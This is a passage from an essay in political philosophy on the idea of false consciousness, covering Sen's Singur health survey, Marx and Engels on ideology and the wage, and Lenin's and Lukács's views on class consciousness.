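# False consciousness: the argument that domination shapes what people want, from Marx to Lukes

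## What a false consciousness argument claims

False consciousness, a term from Marxist social theory, refers to beliefs or desires that misrepresent a person's situation or interests. A social order produces or sustains them, and they help keep that order in place. Friedrich Engels coined the phrase, but the reasoning is older than Marxism. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces it to the English radical William Benbow. Benbow held in 1832 that the people had the power to free themselves and every interest in doing so, and that only ignorance, which their rulers encouraged and gained from, held them back. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, puts Benbow's question in modern terms by asking what secures people's willing compliance with their own domination. Those who answer "false consciousness" usually want both to explain the compliance and to say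 how much it should count. Their critics reply that people under domination mostly see their situation well enough and comply for other reasons.

A much-quoted illustration comes from a health survey that the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health ran in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and the economist Amartya Sen later compared the answers of widowers and widows. In the figures usually quoted from him, 48.5% of widowers called themselves ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5% of widows, although he considered the widows more deprived. Most discussions quote these percentages second-hand, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact size, because a gap a quarter as wide would still need explaining.

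*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) gives the general explanation. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time get used to it. They may not know that things could change, or may have given up hoping, so they learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible. When asked how they are doing, they report little wrong. Sen adds that acute inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

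The survey by itself shows less than its fame suggests. The widowers may have complained more than their health warranted, or the two groups may have differed in age. Showing that the widows misjudged their own health requires a measure of it that does not depend on their opinion. Sen's wider evidence helps somewhat. In 1980 women in southern Asia had a slightly lower life expectancy than men, while in the four other regions of Asia and Africa that he compared, women's life expectancy was 5 to 7% higher than men's. But the excess female mortality he describes in India is among those under 35, most strikingly children, and widows are usually older.

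People in Bihar, a poor Indian state with bad medical services and low literacy, report little illness. People in Kerala report much more, and Americans, disease by disease, report more still. Nobody concludes from this that Americans are the sickest of the three, so self-reports evidently depend a good deal on what people have learned to expect and notice. Low expectations in Bihar can have this effect even if nobody gains from them, whereas a false consciousness argument requires someone, or some arrangement, that gains.

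### The argument in steps

In a hypothetical household, the men get more food, rest and medical attention than the women, and the women do not object. Someone who argues from false consciousness makes four claims about this household and draws a conclusion.

1. The women accept the arrangement.
2. The arrangement harms their real interests.
3. The power that benefits from the arrangement produces or sustains their acceptance.
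4. Without that power at work, they would judge the arrangement differently.
5. So their acceptance is weak evidence that the arrangement serves their interests.

Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true, and most disputes about false consciousness are about one of them.

Acceptance first takes the form of an *expressed preference*, which is what a person says they want or shows they want by voting, choosing or complying. This definition covers people who comply only because they are afraid. Sen warns against taking the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality to protest about. The same caution applies to taking it as evidence of a deluded mind. A silent woman may believe the arrangement is fair, or she may have learned that women who object are punished.

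*Real interests*, as opposed to what a person now says they want, are either what is good for that person or what they would choose free of the power in question. On the first definition, adequate food is good for a widow whether or not she thinks about it. Sen takes roughly this view, since he locates well-being in what a person can do and be, such as being well nourished or avoiding preventable illness. Anyone who takes this view has to defend an account of what is good for people that doesn't depend on their agreement. The second definition requires no such account, because the person's own hypothetical choice settles what their interests are. But then the claim of harm (2) and the claim about what she would have judged (4) become nearly the same, and the same evidence has to support both. The American political scientists whom Lukes criticises identified interests with overt preferences.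 If that is what interests are, nobody can prefer what harms them, and a false consciousness argument is impossible.

Sen also complicates the claim of harm by separating a person's well-being from their *agency*, meaning the goals they pursue, which may include many things besides their own welfare. A mother who eats last so that her children eat enough is less well nourished, but the choice is still hers and she may have made no mistake. To show false consciousness, one would have to show that she holds a false belief (say, that women need less food) or that she would give up this goal if the power behind it were removed.

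*Domination* is power over others that works against their interests. Because harm is part of the definition, anyone who calls a household or a state a system of domination has already assumed the second claim and cannot use that description to prove it.

The third claim requires no conspiracy, as Sen's model of the household shows. Sen treats the division of food and work as a bargain between people who gain from living together but disagree about who gets what. If one party attaches less value to her own well-being, then, other things equal, she gets a worse deal. Her modest view of her own claims therefore helps produce the unequal division. If growing up amid unequal divisions also teaches girls to hold modest views of their claims, the division and the belief sustain each other without anyone planning it. The men benefit from the division and may sincerely think it natural.

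The *relevant counterfactual* is what people would have thought if the power had not been at work, and nobody can observe it directly. The closest evidence comes from people for whom the power has weakened. Sen cites a 1980 study by Zarina Bhatty of women who rolled cheap cigarettes for wages in Allahabad. Most of them said that their earnings had won them better treatment at home, and they had a clear sense of what their work was worth to the family. We would expect this if the fourth claim were true, but it is not proof. Women who already thought well of their own work may have been the ones who sought wages, and a wage changes a woman's bargaining position as well as her opinions.

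### How much the conclusion amounts to

The four claims would weaken acceptance as evidence because a report is informative only to the extent that it would have been different had the facts been different. In an invented example, 90% of women in good health say they are well, but only 20% of women in bad health do. If a woman has an even chance of being in good health, hearing her say "I am well" raises that chance to about 82%. If resignation then sets in, so that 98% of the healthy and 97% of the sick say they are well, the same answer raises the chance to just over 50%. The woman need not be lying, and she may even be right, but her answer now gives almost no information about her health.

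The conclusion is also modest. If acceptance is weak evidence that an arrangement is good for people, it does not become evidence that the arrangement is bad for them, just as a fuel gauge stuck on "full" gives no reason to believe that the tank is empty. Showing that the arrangement is bad takes other evidence. In the argument above, that conclusion rests on the second claim, which needs its own support. A careless version of the argument infers from the women's acceptance that they are deeply conditioned, and from their conditioning that the arrangement must be very bad. On that reasoning, both protest and contentment would prove domination, so nothing the women did could count against the claim.

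### Three ways a belief can be at fault

*Ideology* in the critical sense is a body of ideas that is in some way false or distorting and supports a form of domination. The word also has milder uses, as when people call any political programme an ideology. Marx did not settle on one meaning. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* distinguishes three accounts in his writings (ideology as a superstructure, as the ruling ideas of the rulers, and as false consciousness), none of which he worked out in detail.

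What, then, is wrong with an ideological belief? The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished three possible faults.

The belief itself may be false. Sen takes an example from Maria Mies, who studied women making lace at home in Narsapur, India. Their lace sold on the world market, but they wrongly regarded making it as a spare-time activity of housewives rather than as work, and so did not bargain for a proper wage.

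The fault may lie in the belief's origin. A mill owner might believe that long hours build character because the belief spares him guilt about his workers, without realizing that this is why he holds it. His motive gives others a reason to check the belief, and would give him one if he recognized it, but it does not make the belief false.

The fault may also lie in a belief's effects, since even a true belief can keep a bad arrangement going. Workers in a company town may think that a strike would fail. They may be right, partly because everybody thinks so and nobody will walk out first.

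A belief is not refuted by having a discreditable origin or a convenient function. In a passage reproduced in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School (2013)*, Geuss describes critical theorists as criticising a form of consciousness for being false, a delusion, and not for being nasty or immoral. A false consciousness argument in the full sense therefore has to show an error or distortion in what people think or want, and connect it to a social order that benefits from it. It does not apply to the workers who rightly expect their strike to fail, because their expectation is correct.

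Sen (1992) argues in *Objectivity and Position* that explaining where a belief comes from does not make it more objective or show that it was inevitable. In a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, many people will believe that women lack the skill, and their education and surroundings may fully explain why. But a person living in that society can look at the same facts and reach the opposite view, so a critic of the belief need not be an outsider who claims to see what no member of the society could.

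### What false consciousness is not

People often get their interests wrong through plain error, without anyone's power playing a part. Sen describes a badly frightened person who takes a rolled umbrella for a gun. The mistake has an explanation, but no social order depends on it, and a second look would clear it up. The same is true of a voter who misreads a tax table. The case begins to change if a newspaper owner who gains from the misreading prints the table in a misleading form year after year.

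Another case is preference falsification, or lying under pressure about what one wants. A tenant praises her landlord in front of the landlord's agent and curses him at home. Her stated preference is a poor guide to her interests, so to an outsider she looks just like a tenant who sincerely admires the landlord. But her beliefs are not mistaken. She needs protection from eviction, and explaining her true interests to her would not help.

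Sensible adjustment to limits is harder to separate from false consciousness. A woman who stops wanting a job that no employer will give her has an adaptive preference, a preference adjusted to the options she has or believes she has. Sen acknowledges that adjusting desires this way can be sensible, since it saves a person from constant frustration. Whether it also involves false consciousness depends on what else she believes. She may know that the job exists, that women could do it and that employers shut them out, in which case she has adapted without being deceived. But if she has come to think that women are unfit for the job, her adaptation rests on a falsehood that benefits those who keep the job for themselves. Many real people will be somewhere between these two cases, and may not be able to say where.

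These alternatives matter because compliance has many possible causes. Lukes reproduces a checklist by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why subordinates might not rebel. They may be rebelling covertly. They may get enough in return, or the system may provide other things they value, such as esteem. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or resistance may take more resources than they have. Only one entry, that subordinates remain unaware of their true interests, describes false consciousness, and even that entry allows for simple repression or a lack of alternative ideas as the cause. Tilly's last entry is "all of the above", and Lukes agrees with it. If they are right, the useful question in any given case is how much of the compliance false belief explains, and showing that it explains some is not enough to establish that it explains most.

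### Diagnosis, discounting and overruling

Suppose that all four claims hold in some case. What may anyone do about it? Three different things tend to run together here.

*Diagnosis* is saying that a preference is distorted. The argument in steps, if it succeeds, delivers this and nothing more.

*Discounting* a preference means giving it less weight in a decision. A health officer in Singur who sent doctors wherever people complained most would have sent them to the widowers. An officer who discounted the complaints would have gone by body weight, infection and death rates instead. To justify this, she needs the further premise that people's answers matter in this decision as evidence of their needs, and that she has better evidence. This premise is easy to grant for doctors' visits but not for elections. We count a vote because the voter is entitled to a say, whether or not the vote is good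 evidence of what would benefit the voter. A diagnosis of false consciousness, even a correct one, does not remove that entitlement.

*Overruling* a preference means acting against it. If a widow refuses treatment and the officer treats her anyway, the officer has overruled her. Justifying this takes much more than evidence about health. The officer must have some right to act against the refusal, and must expect the treatment to do more good than the coercion does harm. The officer also needs some reason to trust that her own judgment is free of the kind of distortion she has found in the widow's. The four claims establish none of this, because they concern only the widow and the order she lives in.

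"She doesn't really want that" can mean that her wish has a suspicious history, that we should not give it much weight, or that we may act without her consent. Because the same words can express all three claims, it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. People who defend only the first are often understood to be making the third.

Sen shows that one can make the diagnosis and discount people's perceptions of their interests without overruling them. He makes the diagnosis in strong terms and denies that those perceptions are definitive guides to people's interests. Yet he also warns against seeing a woman as a "patient" rather than an "agent", and he looks to women's own political activity to correct the biases he describes. His evidence on paid work suggests a practical way to avoid overruling anyone, which is to open the option, let people decline it, and ask them again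 once they have some experience of it. This is slower than deciding for them, and it requires somebody who is able and willing to open the option.

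## Marx and Engels on ideology and class interest

Anyone who argues that people have a false consciousness must explain how those at the bottom of an unequal society come to accept it. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave two explanations, about twenty years apart, and only one of them requires anyone to spread the illusion.

### Ruling ideas

Marx and Engels gave the earlier account in *The German Ideology*, a set of manuscripts from 1845–46. They argued that the ruling ideas of any epoch are the ideas of its ruling class, because whoever controls the means of material production (land, mills, machinery) also controls the means of mental production, which would include printing presses and schools. People without such means are generally subject to the ideas of those who have them.

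Marx thinks the rulers believe their own ideology. Some of them, he says, specialise in thinking and make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. The rest are busy running things and accept these ideas more passively. His example is a country where the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are contending for power. The separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine there, and its believers call it an eternal law, although it reflects a temporary balance of forces.

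A rising class has to present its own interest as everybody's, which is only partly deception. Marx remarks in a marginal note that the illusion of common interests is true in the beginning, because the rising class and the other non-ruling classes share an interest in getting rid of the old rulers. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, many workers got the chance to rise, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves. A labourer who cheered the Revolution may therefore have been right to oppose the aristocracy but have overestimated how much he would gain.

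Control of the presses explains what people can read better than it explains what they believe. A tenant may hear the landlord's opinions every week and think them nonsense. Even if those opinions serve the landlord's interests, that does not explain why a tenant would believe them. Marx seems not to have thought that workers had absorbed their rulers' theories. Elsewhere in the manuscripts he writes that the philosophers' theoretical notions do not exist for the proletariat (the wage workers), and that if workers ever had any such notions, such as religion, circumstances dissolved them long ago. This was surely too sweeping a claim about what workers believed in the 1840s, but it suggests that he did not mean the passage on ruling ideas to explain why workers tolerated their conditions.

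### The wage

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes an illusion that does not depend on control of the press. In his example, a worker's labour creates value of 6 shillings in a 12-hour day, or sixpence an hour, and the employer pays a wage of 3 shillings. Marx does not think the employer has cheated. In his view, the worker sells *labour-power*, the capacity to work, rather than labour itself. Like other commodities, labour-power tends to sell for what it costs to produce, which here is the 3 shillings that keep the worker alive and fit for another day. The worker replaces that sum in six hours and spends the other six producing 3 shillings for the employer, unpaid.

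The worker can't see any of this from the wage. Someone who receives 3 shillings for 12 hours seems to have earned threepence for every hour. Marx contrasts wage labour with the corvée and slavery. Under the corvée, peasants owed compulsory labour to a lord, and they did it at a different time and place from their work for themselves, so anyone could tell the two apart. All of a wage worker's labour looks paid, whereas all of a slave's looks unpaid, including the part that covers the slave's own keep.

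Several ordinary facts make it look as if employers buy labour by the hour. The employer pays after the work is done, as one might pay for a finished article. A longer day brings a higher wage, and one worker may earn more than another at the same job. Marx replies that a machine also costs more to hire for a week than for a day, yet nobody concludes that the machine itself has no price.

Employers are under the same illusion. They buy everything as cheaply as they can, so they attribute their profit to buying low and selling high. Economists, including Adam Smith, took the phrase "price of labour" from everyday speech and then argued about what determined it. Marx says that such appearances arise "directly and spontaneously as current modes of thought", but that it takes science to discover the relation behind them.

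Commodity fetishism, which Marx describes in the first chapter of the same volume, has a similar source. People who produce separately deal with one another mainly by exchanging goods, so relations between producers look like relations between products. If twenty yards of linen are worth one coat, that value comes to seem a property of the linen itself, much like its weight.

The wage example relies on Marx's theory of value, which assumes that labour alone creates the new value in a product. Most economists today reject that assumption. Without it, we cannot say that six of the twelve hours go unpaid, and a worker who thinks the wage covers the whole day has made no mistake. A defender might make the weaker claim that a contract between apparent equals hides how little choice people without property have about working for a wage, but someone who would go hungry without the job usually knows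 it. Marx also cites no testimony from workers in this chapter. He infers how the wage must look to a worker by putting himself in the worker's place.

If Marx's later account is right, the illusion needs a different remedy. On the earlier account, a workers' newspaper might do a good deal to dispel it, but on the later one, even closing every employer's newspaper would leave the pay packet looking the same. Employers gain from the illusion, but they produce it only by paying wages in the normal way.

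### Engels's letter of 1893

Neither account uses the phrase "false consciousness". Engels used it in a private letter to the German socialist writer Franz Mehring on 14 July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. Mehring had sent him a book with an appendix on the materialist theory of history. Engels praised the appendix but added that he and Marx had put all their effort into deriving ideas from economic facts and had neglected to explain how the ideas come about.

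*Engels to Franz Mehring* describes ideology as a process that "the so-called thinker" carries out consciously, but with a false consciousness. The thinker does not know the real motives that impel him, "otherwise it would not be an ideological process at all". He imagines false ones instead. Because he works only with thoughts, his own or those of his predecessors, he assumes that these thoughts ultimately come from thought itself.

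Engels attributes false consciousness here to theorists, as his examples show. People suppose that Luther and Calvin overcame Catholicism, or that Rousseau overcame Montesquieu, purely by having better arguments. They credit Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists (who wanted the state to manage trade for national advantage) to a correct understanding that had been available all along, and overlook the economic changes behind it. Engels jokes that, on this view, if Richard the Lionheart had introduced free trade instead of going on crusade, Europe would have avoided five hundred years of misery.

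The mistake is about where one's ideas come from, which is the fault of origin among the three that Geuss distinguished. Smith could have been wrong about why he favoured free trade and right about its effects. Another English translation, *Letter from Engels to Franz Mehring in Berlin*, has "real motive forces" where the first version has "real motives". The second version suits the examples better, because Engels is saying that economic changes moved Luther's thinking without his knowing it, not that Luther had a hidden selfish purpose.

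Engels does not mention workers who adopt their rulers' ideas in the passage. The only workers in the letter are German, and he says that they have put their country back at the front of the historical movement. People who now use "false consciousness" to describe a worker who votes for his boss's party are using the phrase in a later sense. The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy had used a similar phrase early in the nineteenth century. Roberts quotes him on "a false and blind consciousness" that is formed in us by illusions and leads us away from reason.

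Further on, Engels comes close to the later idea without using the phrase. He tells Mehring that destroying the patriotic legends about the Prussian monarchy would be one of the most effective ways to abolish it, and that the monarchy hides class domination. Here the public's false beliefs help keep an order in place. He adds that destroying the legends is not strictly a precondition for abolishing the monarchy, so he regards the beliefs as a support that the order could lose and still stand for a while.

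### What is false in ideology

If the ideologist's error concerns his own motives, the error of the people who accept his ideas concerns their interests, according to the philosopher Brian Leiter (2024) in *How Are Ideologies False?* More exactly, Leiter holds that their errors favour a dominant class at the expense of a much larger subordinate one.

Leiter finds two such errors in Marx. In the "Interests Mistake", people believe that what is good for one class is good for all. The peasants and urban workers who did the fighting in the French Revolution thought that political liberties would emancipate everyone, but those liberties mainly benefited people who already had money and education. (Marx's marginal note suggests that he thought this belief less wrong than Leiter's summary implies.) In the "Necessity Mistake", people believe that an arrangement is natural or unavoidable when it could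 be different. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued that the luxury spending of landlords kept the economy going and that relief for the poor would only increase their numbers until they were no better off.

Malthus acknowledged that the poor were miserable but told them that their misery was necessary. Leiter uses this example to separate *intrinsic* interests, which are things good in themselves or essential to survival, from *extrinsic* interests (others call them instrumental), which are the means to those things. Leiter reads Marx as mostly concerned with mistakes about means. Poor people know that they want food, shelter and rest, but they wrongly blame the lack of these on something other than the economic system.

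This makes Marx's claim much easier to believe than the claim about the widows of Singur, who on Sen's interpretation had stopped noticing that they were ill. Marx's claim does not require workers to be unaware of their hunger. The one exception is expressive work, meaning work people do for its own sake once their physical needs are met. Leiter thinks Marx also believed that human beings need such work, and that people worn down by wage labour might not realise that they need it. They would then be mistaken about an intrinsic interest, but this argument is convincing only if people really have the need.

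The drawback of Leiter's reading is that the charge of ideology depends on whether Marx was right about causes. If capitalism, perhaps with reforms, meets most people's basic needs better than the alternatives would, then workers who support it are not making the mistake Marx attributes to them. Leiter accepts that the charge requires a view of people's real interests. He compares it with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson's claim that liberal elites pass off their own interests as everyone's. Marxists say much the same about owners of capital, and only a view about what is actually good for most people can decide between the two charges.

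Joe McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, thinks it is misguided to look for an error in ideology. He argues that for Marx ideology is "not an epistemological category". On his reading, calling an idea ideological says what part it plays in the struggle between classes, and leaves open whether it is true. In an 1859 preface, Marx wrote of the ideological forms in which people become conscious of the conflict and fight it out. McCarney takes this to cover all parties to the conflict, and Marx certainly did not think they were all equally mistaken. The *Communist Manifesto* applies the word "ideologists" even to members of the bourgeoisie who have come to understand the whole historical movement and gone over to the workers.

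People who disagree with McCarney usually cite a sentence in *The German Ideology*. In the standard translation, human beings appear upside down "in all ideology", as in a camera obscura (a dark box in which light from a small hole forms an inverted image). McCarney points out that the German, *in der ganzen Ideologie*, can also mean "in the whole ideology", which would refer to the German philosophy that Marx was attacking. He also notes that Marx often writes of "ideological deception" and "ideological distortion", and argues that the adjective would add nothing if ideology were deceptive by definition. This argument is weaker, because the adjective could specify which kind of deception Marx meant. McCarney thinks this reply fits the particular passages badly.

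The 1859 preface is good evidence that Marx did not always use "ideology" to mean something false. But McCarney's thesis cannot account for Engels's letter, which defines ideology partly by the thinker's ignorance of what moves him. Even if McCarney is right about the word, Marx still thought that the wage makes the real relation between worker and employer invisible. McCarney would classify a true socialist theory that helps workers fight their employers as ideology, but Leiter would not.

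### Whether Marx and Engels held the theory at all

Roberts goes further than McCarney and argues that the familiar theory that false beliefs keep the dominated from freeing themselves was never Marx and Engels's own. Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in 1796 for a science of ideas that would help people reason their way out of error. Marx copied out several pages of his work in 1844. When he and Engels attacked "the German ideology" soon afterwards, Roberts says, they meant much the same thing by the word: the project of freeing people by correcting their ideas, which they thought was ridiculous. The German philosophers believed that wrong ideas held people in bondage, so later Marxists who say this about workers have adopted the position that Marx and Engels were mocking.

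On this reading, the sentence about ruling ideas means simply that the dominant class controls the presses, libraries and universities, while the dominated face censorship, illiteracy and exhausting work. Roberts notes that Marx and Engels never deny that revolutionary thought can emerge, and say only that it presupposes a revolutionary class. The publication history of the manuscripts supports his case. Parts of them were first published in 1926 and the whole in 1932, so the Russian revolutionary leader Vladimir Lenin never saw them, and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács wrote *History and Class Consciousness* (1923) without them. Roberts traces the theory of false consciousness to the politics of Lenin and his successors. He grants, though, that any movement that wants the oppressed to free themselves will tend to produce such a theory, because it has to explain why they have not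 already done so.

This is persuasive as an interpretation of *The German Ideology*, where Marx writes that mental criticism cannot dissolve such ideas and that only the overthrow of the social relations behind them can. It fits the later writings less well. In *Capital* he calls the wage form the basis of the legal notions of both worker and capitalist, and of capitalism's "illusions as to liberty", so he did think that workers held beliefs that misrepresented their situation. Engels, in his remark about the Prussian legends, also treats public error as a support of class rule. The texts suggest that both men believed that the dominated had something like false consciousness, but did not think it was the main thing holding them down.

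In his published reply, *Marxism as Idealism?*, Jensen Suther calls Roberts's readings of the classic texts "forced and often tendentious", but he declines to contest them passage by passage. His main objection is philosophical. On Roberts's preferred account of ideology, institutions shape people into agents of a certain kind, and rivalry between institutions makes change possible. Suther replies that this leaves out the reasons for supporting one institution against another, and that without such reasons nobody can be said to act at all. He cites Marx's 1845 notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, where Marx criticizes materialists who treat people as products of their circumstances and forget that people change those circumstances and that "the educator must himself be educated".

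Roberts and Suther also disagree about freedom. Roberts values freedom from domination as a means, because it lets people pursue their own aims. Suther considers freedom the highest end, and thinks people discover this when arrangements that deny it fail. The disagreement affects who counts as deceived. Suppose a worker would rather have higher wages than a say in how the factory runs. She may simply have other priorities if freedom is a means, but if it is everyone's highest end, she has misunderstood what she wants.

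Suther is right that a political movement has to give people reasons, but it can do so without presupposing that they were deluded before. Workers who were right to expect a strike to fail gain a reason to strike when they learn that the next shift will join them.

### Workers must free themselves

In October 1864 Marx drafted rules for the International Workingmen's Association, or First International, a federation of workers' organisations founded in London that year. The *General Rules* open with the principle that "the emancipation of the working classes must be conquered by the working classes themselves", then state the aim as equal rights and duties and the abolition of all class rule. This aim suggests one reason for the principle, since an educated minority that freed the workers would probably end up ruling them.

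By 1879 the idea that workers must free themselves had opponents inside the socialist movement. Karl Höchberg, Eduard Bernstein and Carl August Schramm wrote an article arguing that the German Social Democrats should give up revolution for reform. They added that ordinary workers lacked the leisure to master parliamentary business, so the party needed representatives with more time and opportunity to study. Marx and Engels replied that September in *Strategy and Tactics of the Class Struggle*, a private circular to the party's leaders. In a version published in English in 1931 as *Letter from Marx and Engels to August Bebel*, they say the article implies that the working class cannot free itself and must accept the leadership of "educated and propertied" bourgeois. Towards the end of *Strategy and Tactics of the Class Struggle*, they refuse to work with anyone who openly says that workers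 are too ignorant to emancipate themselves.

This is consistent with their view that workers are under an illusion about their wages, in part because education and property don't protect anyone from that illusion. Employers share it, and so did the best economists of the time. A Reichstag full of lawyers and manufacturers would therefore have understood the wage no better than workers did. If Leiter is right, workers also already know what they need and are wrong only about how to get it, and people can often correct that sort of mistake by trying something and seeing it fail. For example, union members who win a rise and find themselves no more secure a few years later have learned, without being taught, that the rise was not enough.

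This does not fully remove the tension. Marx says that the relation behind the wage "must first be discovered by science", and most people with the time to discover it were not factory hands. He and Engels were themselves educated outsiders of the kind the *Manifesto* describes as going over to the workers. They evidently thought it legitimate to tell workers that they were mistaken. The principle of self-emancipation allows this, because workers can listen to a diagnosis and reject it, but it does not allow those who make the diagnosis to act in the workers' place.

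The harder problem is how strong the illusion is supposed to be. If it is strong enough to explain why workers do not revolt, it is unclear how they could escape it by their own efforts. If strikes and hard times can dispel it, it explains rather little of their inaction, and the need to keep a job probably explains more. Marx and Engels leaned towards the view that it could be dispelled. They expected workers to learn mostly from changes in their circumstances, a prediction that could fail. Lukács, writing after several European revolutions had failed, gave a much larger role to the party, which he thought had a class consciousness that most workers had not reached.

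## Lenin and Lukács on the consciousness a class ought to have

Lenin's *What Is To Be Done?* (1902) makes the best-known case for giving a party this role. The pamphlet argues against other Russian Marxists, whom Lenin called Economists. They wanted the movement to concentrate on pay and working conditions. Their newspaper told workers to fight for themselves and their children rather than for some future generation, and some workers agreed that an extra kopek on the rouble was worth more than any socialism.

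Lenin saw progress among Russian workers, who had smashed machines in desperation in earlier decades but by the 1890s were timing their strikes, making definite demands and discussing what had happened in other places. But he argued that the strikers did not and could not know that their interests were irreconcilable with the whole political and social system. He claimed that "the history of all countries" shows that workers by their own efforts reach only *trade-union consciousness*, the conviction that they should form unions, fight their employers and press the government for labour laws. Educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, had worked out the theory of socialism, so socialist consciousness had to come to the workers "from without". Lenin supported this by quoting Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, who held that socialism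 requires scientific knowledge and that bourgeois intellectuals are the ones who have it.

Lenin thinks workers can't develop an outlook of their own because a society divided into classes offers only two ideologies, bourgeois and socialist. He uses "ideology" in one of its milder senses here, since he does not think socialism false. Bourgeois ideology is older and more fully developed, and its supporters have far more means of spreading it, so a movement that takes the line of least resistance will end up under bourgeois influence. This resembles the argument about ruling ideas in *The German Ideology*.

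The weak point is Lenin's claim that the only choices are bourgeois and socialist ideology. He lists Catholic, monarchist and liberal trade unions in Germany alongside the socialist ones, and he can call the others bourgeois only by assuming that anything not socialist is bourgeois. He also admits that some workers, such as the French printer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and the German tailor Wilhelm Weitling, helped to create socialist theory, but he says they did so as theoreticians and not as workers. If every worker who arrives at socialism counts as a theoretician, no example could show that workers can arrive at it by themselves.

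### How far Lenin trusted workers

In *Lenin Rediscovered* (2006), the historian Lars Lih rejects the usual view that the passage expresses distrust of workers. He reads Lenin as an enthusiastic follower of the German Social Democrats, who saw their task as merging socialism with the workers' movement. On this reading, Lenin expected Russian workers to respond eagerly once somebody brought them the socialist message, and he criticized revolutionaries for lagging behind them.

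Several remarks in the chapter support Lih. Lenin opens it by saying that the movement's strength lies in the awakening of the masses and its weakness in the revolutionary leaders' lack of consciousness and initiative. In one note he says that workers read everything written for intellectuals, and that only "a few (bad) intellectuals" think it enough to tell them about factory conditions. In another he grants that workers gravitate towards socialism of their own accord because it explains their misery better than any other theory. But he adds that bourgeois ideology imposes itself on them even more strongly.

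The phrase "from without" is also ambiguous. Kautsky meant from outside the working class, but later in the pamphlet Lenin explains it as from outside the economic struggle, that is, outside the dealings between workers and employers. A lathe operator could acquire such knowledge by finding out how the police treat students and peasants, without ever meeting an intellectual. *Consciousness from without* (1995), a close study of the passage, concludes that it does not contradict the principle that workers must free themselves.

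Lih is probably right that Lenin expected workers to respond to the party, but that leaves open who decides when they have gone wrong. Lenin tells Social Democrats to "combat spontaneity" and to divert the movement from its trade-union course. If the members of a union want only higher wages, a party that follows this advice does more than diagnose their error. It discounts what they say they want, even if it uses only argument to change their minds.

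### Reification

György Lukács served in the short-lived Hungarian Soviet government of 1919 and wrote most of *History and Class Consciousness* in exile after its defeat. He wanted to explain why workers had not taken power when the old order seemed to be collapsing. His explanation begins with *reification*, the process by which relations between people come to look like relations between things, with laws of their own that nobody can change.

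The idea builds on Marx's account of commodity fetishism. *Georg Lukacs*, an essay in the socialist journal Links, adds that Lukács had independently rediscovered much of what Marx called alienation in manuscripts that became known only in 1932. Lukács thinks that once people produce almost everything for sale, and sell their own capacity to work as well, the illusion Marx found in the exchange of goods spreads to the rest of life. A factory splits a job into small timed operations, and the worker has to fit into a process that seems to run by itself. The factory's owner is in much the same position in the market. He studies prices as a farmer studies the weather, although prices result from what he and other people do.

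People who see only their own part of this process take society to be a collection of separate facts. In the essay on reification, Lukács says that we cannot understand historical facts if we give up trying to know the whole they belong to. He thinks the most important symptom among workers is that they separate economic questions from political ones. A miner may strike for better pay in the spring and vote for the mine owner's party in the autumn without thinking the two have much to do with each other.

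He may also have a reason to vote for the owner's party, which might protect his church or the coal price on which his job depends. To call his vote a symptom of reification, one has to show that he overlooked the connection rather than weighing it against something else.

### Why the proletariat can see the whole

Lukács does not think that every class can overcome reification. In *Class Consciousness* (1920), the fullest account of the idea, he asks how much of society each class could understand without giving up its own interests.

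Small farmers and shopkeepers want to stop or reverse the development of capitalism. Lukács says that if they fully understood their situation, they would see that this was hopeless, so their interests keep them from understanding it. Capitalists can understand a great deal, and their economists discovered much that nobody in feudal society could have known, but they cannot explain why capitalism has crises. He thinks a sound explanation exists, but to accept it capitalists would have to look at society from the standpoint of another class, which no class will do unless it is ready to give up power.

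The proletariat is different because it cannot free itself without abolishing classes. It has no privilege to protect, so it has no need to hide anything from itself. The essay on reification adds an argument from experience. When an employer lengthens the working day by an hour, the employer sees a change in a quantity, but the worker loses an hour of life. Workers are the only commodity that can become conscious of being one, and when they do, they start to see the human relations behind such quantities.

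Both arguments show at most that workers have an advantage in understanding society. A person with no motive for overlooking something may still fail to see it, and someone who feels the length of the working day may know nothing about what causes a banking crisis. The argument from interest also assumes that workers need the abolition of classes, which is something they are supposed to discover. Lukács concedes part of this when he says that the proletariat's position gives it only the possibility of understanding society, and that turning this into actual knowledge takes conscious effort and self-criticism.

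### Imputed class consciousness

If workers made full use of this possibility, they would have what Lukács calls *imputed class consciousness*, the thoughts a class would have if it fully grasped its situation and interests. The German word for "imputed" is *zugerechnet*, which Stedman Jones prefers to translate as "ascribed" in *The Marxism of the Early Lukacs*.

1. Identify a typical position in the process of production, such as that of people who live by selling their labour-power. Any society has only a limited number of these.
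2. Work out what interests the position gives people, both in immediate action and in the structure of society as a whole.
3. Infer what people in that position would think and feel if they were able to assess all this. The result is the class consciousness imputed to them.

Lukács says that this consciousness is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members of the class think, and he warns that even the most revolutionary worker is a long way from it. He asks what people would think if they understood everything that matters about their position. This demands more than the relevant counterfactual, which only removes the power at work, because a worker whom nobody had deceived might still be too tired or too badly informed to reach that understanding.

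Lukács's claim is about what workers would think under conditions that do not exist, so what they think now cannot refute it. If a survey of 10,000 factory workers found that 90% wanted higher wages and 5% wanted to abolish wage labour, he could accept every figure and still hold his view. He says that "opportunists", his word for socialists who settle for reform, confuse workers' actual state of mind with the consciousness of their class.

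It is legitimate to claim that a class ought to have a particular consciousness. A chess analyst can be right that Black ought to sacrifice the bishop even if most players would keep it, and one can refute the analyst by showing that the sacrifice loses. But chess players agree about what counts as winning, whereas workers may not agree about what they want from politics.

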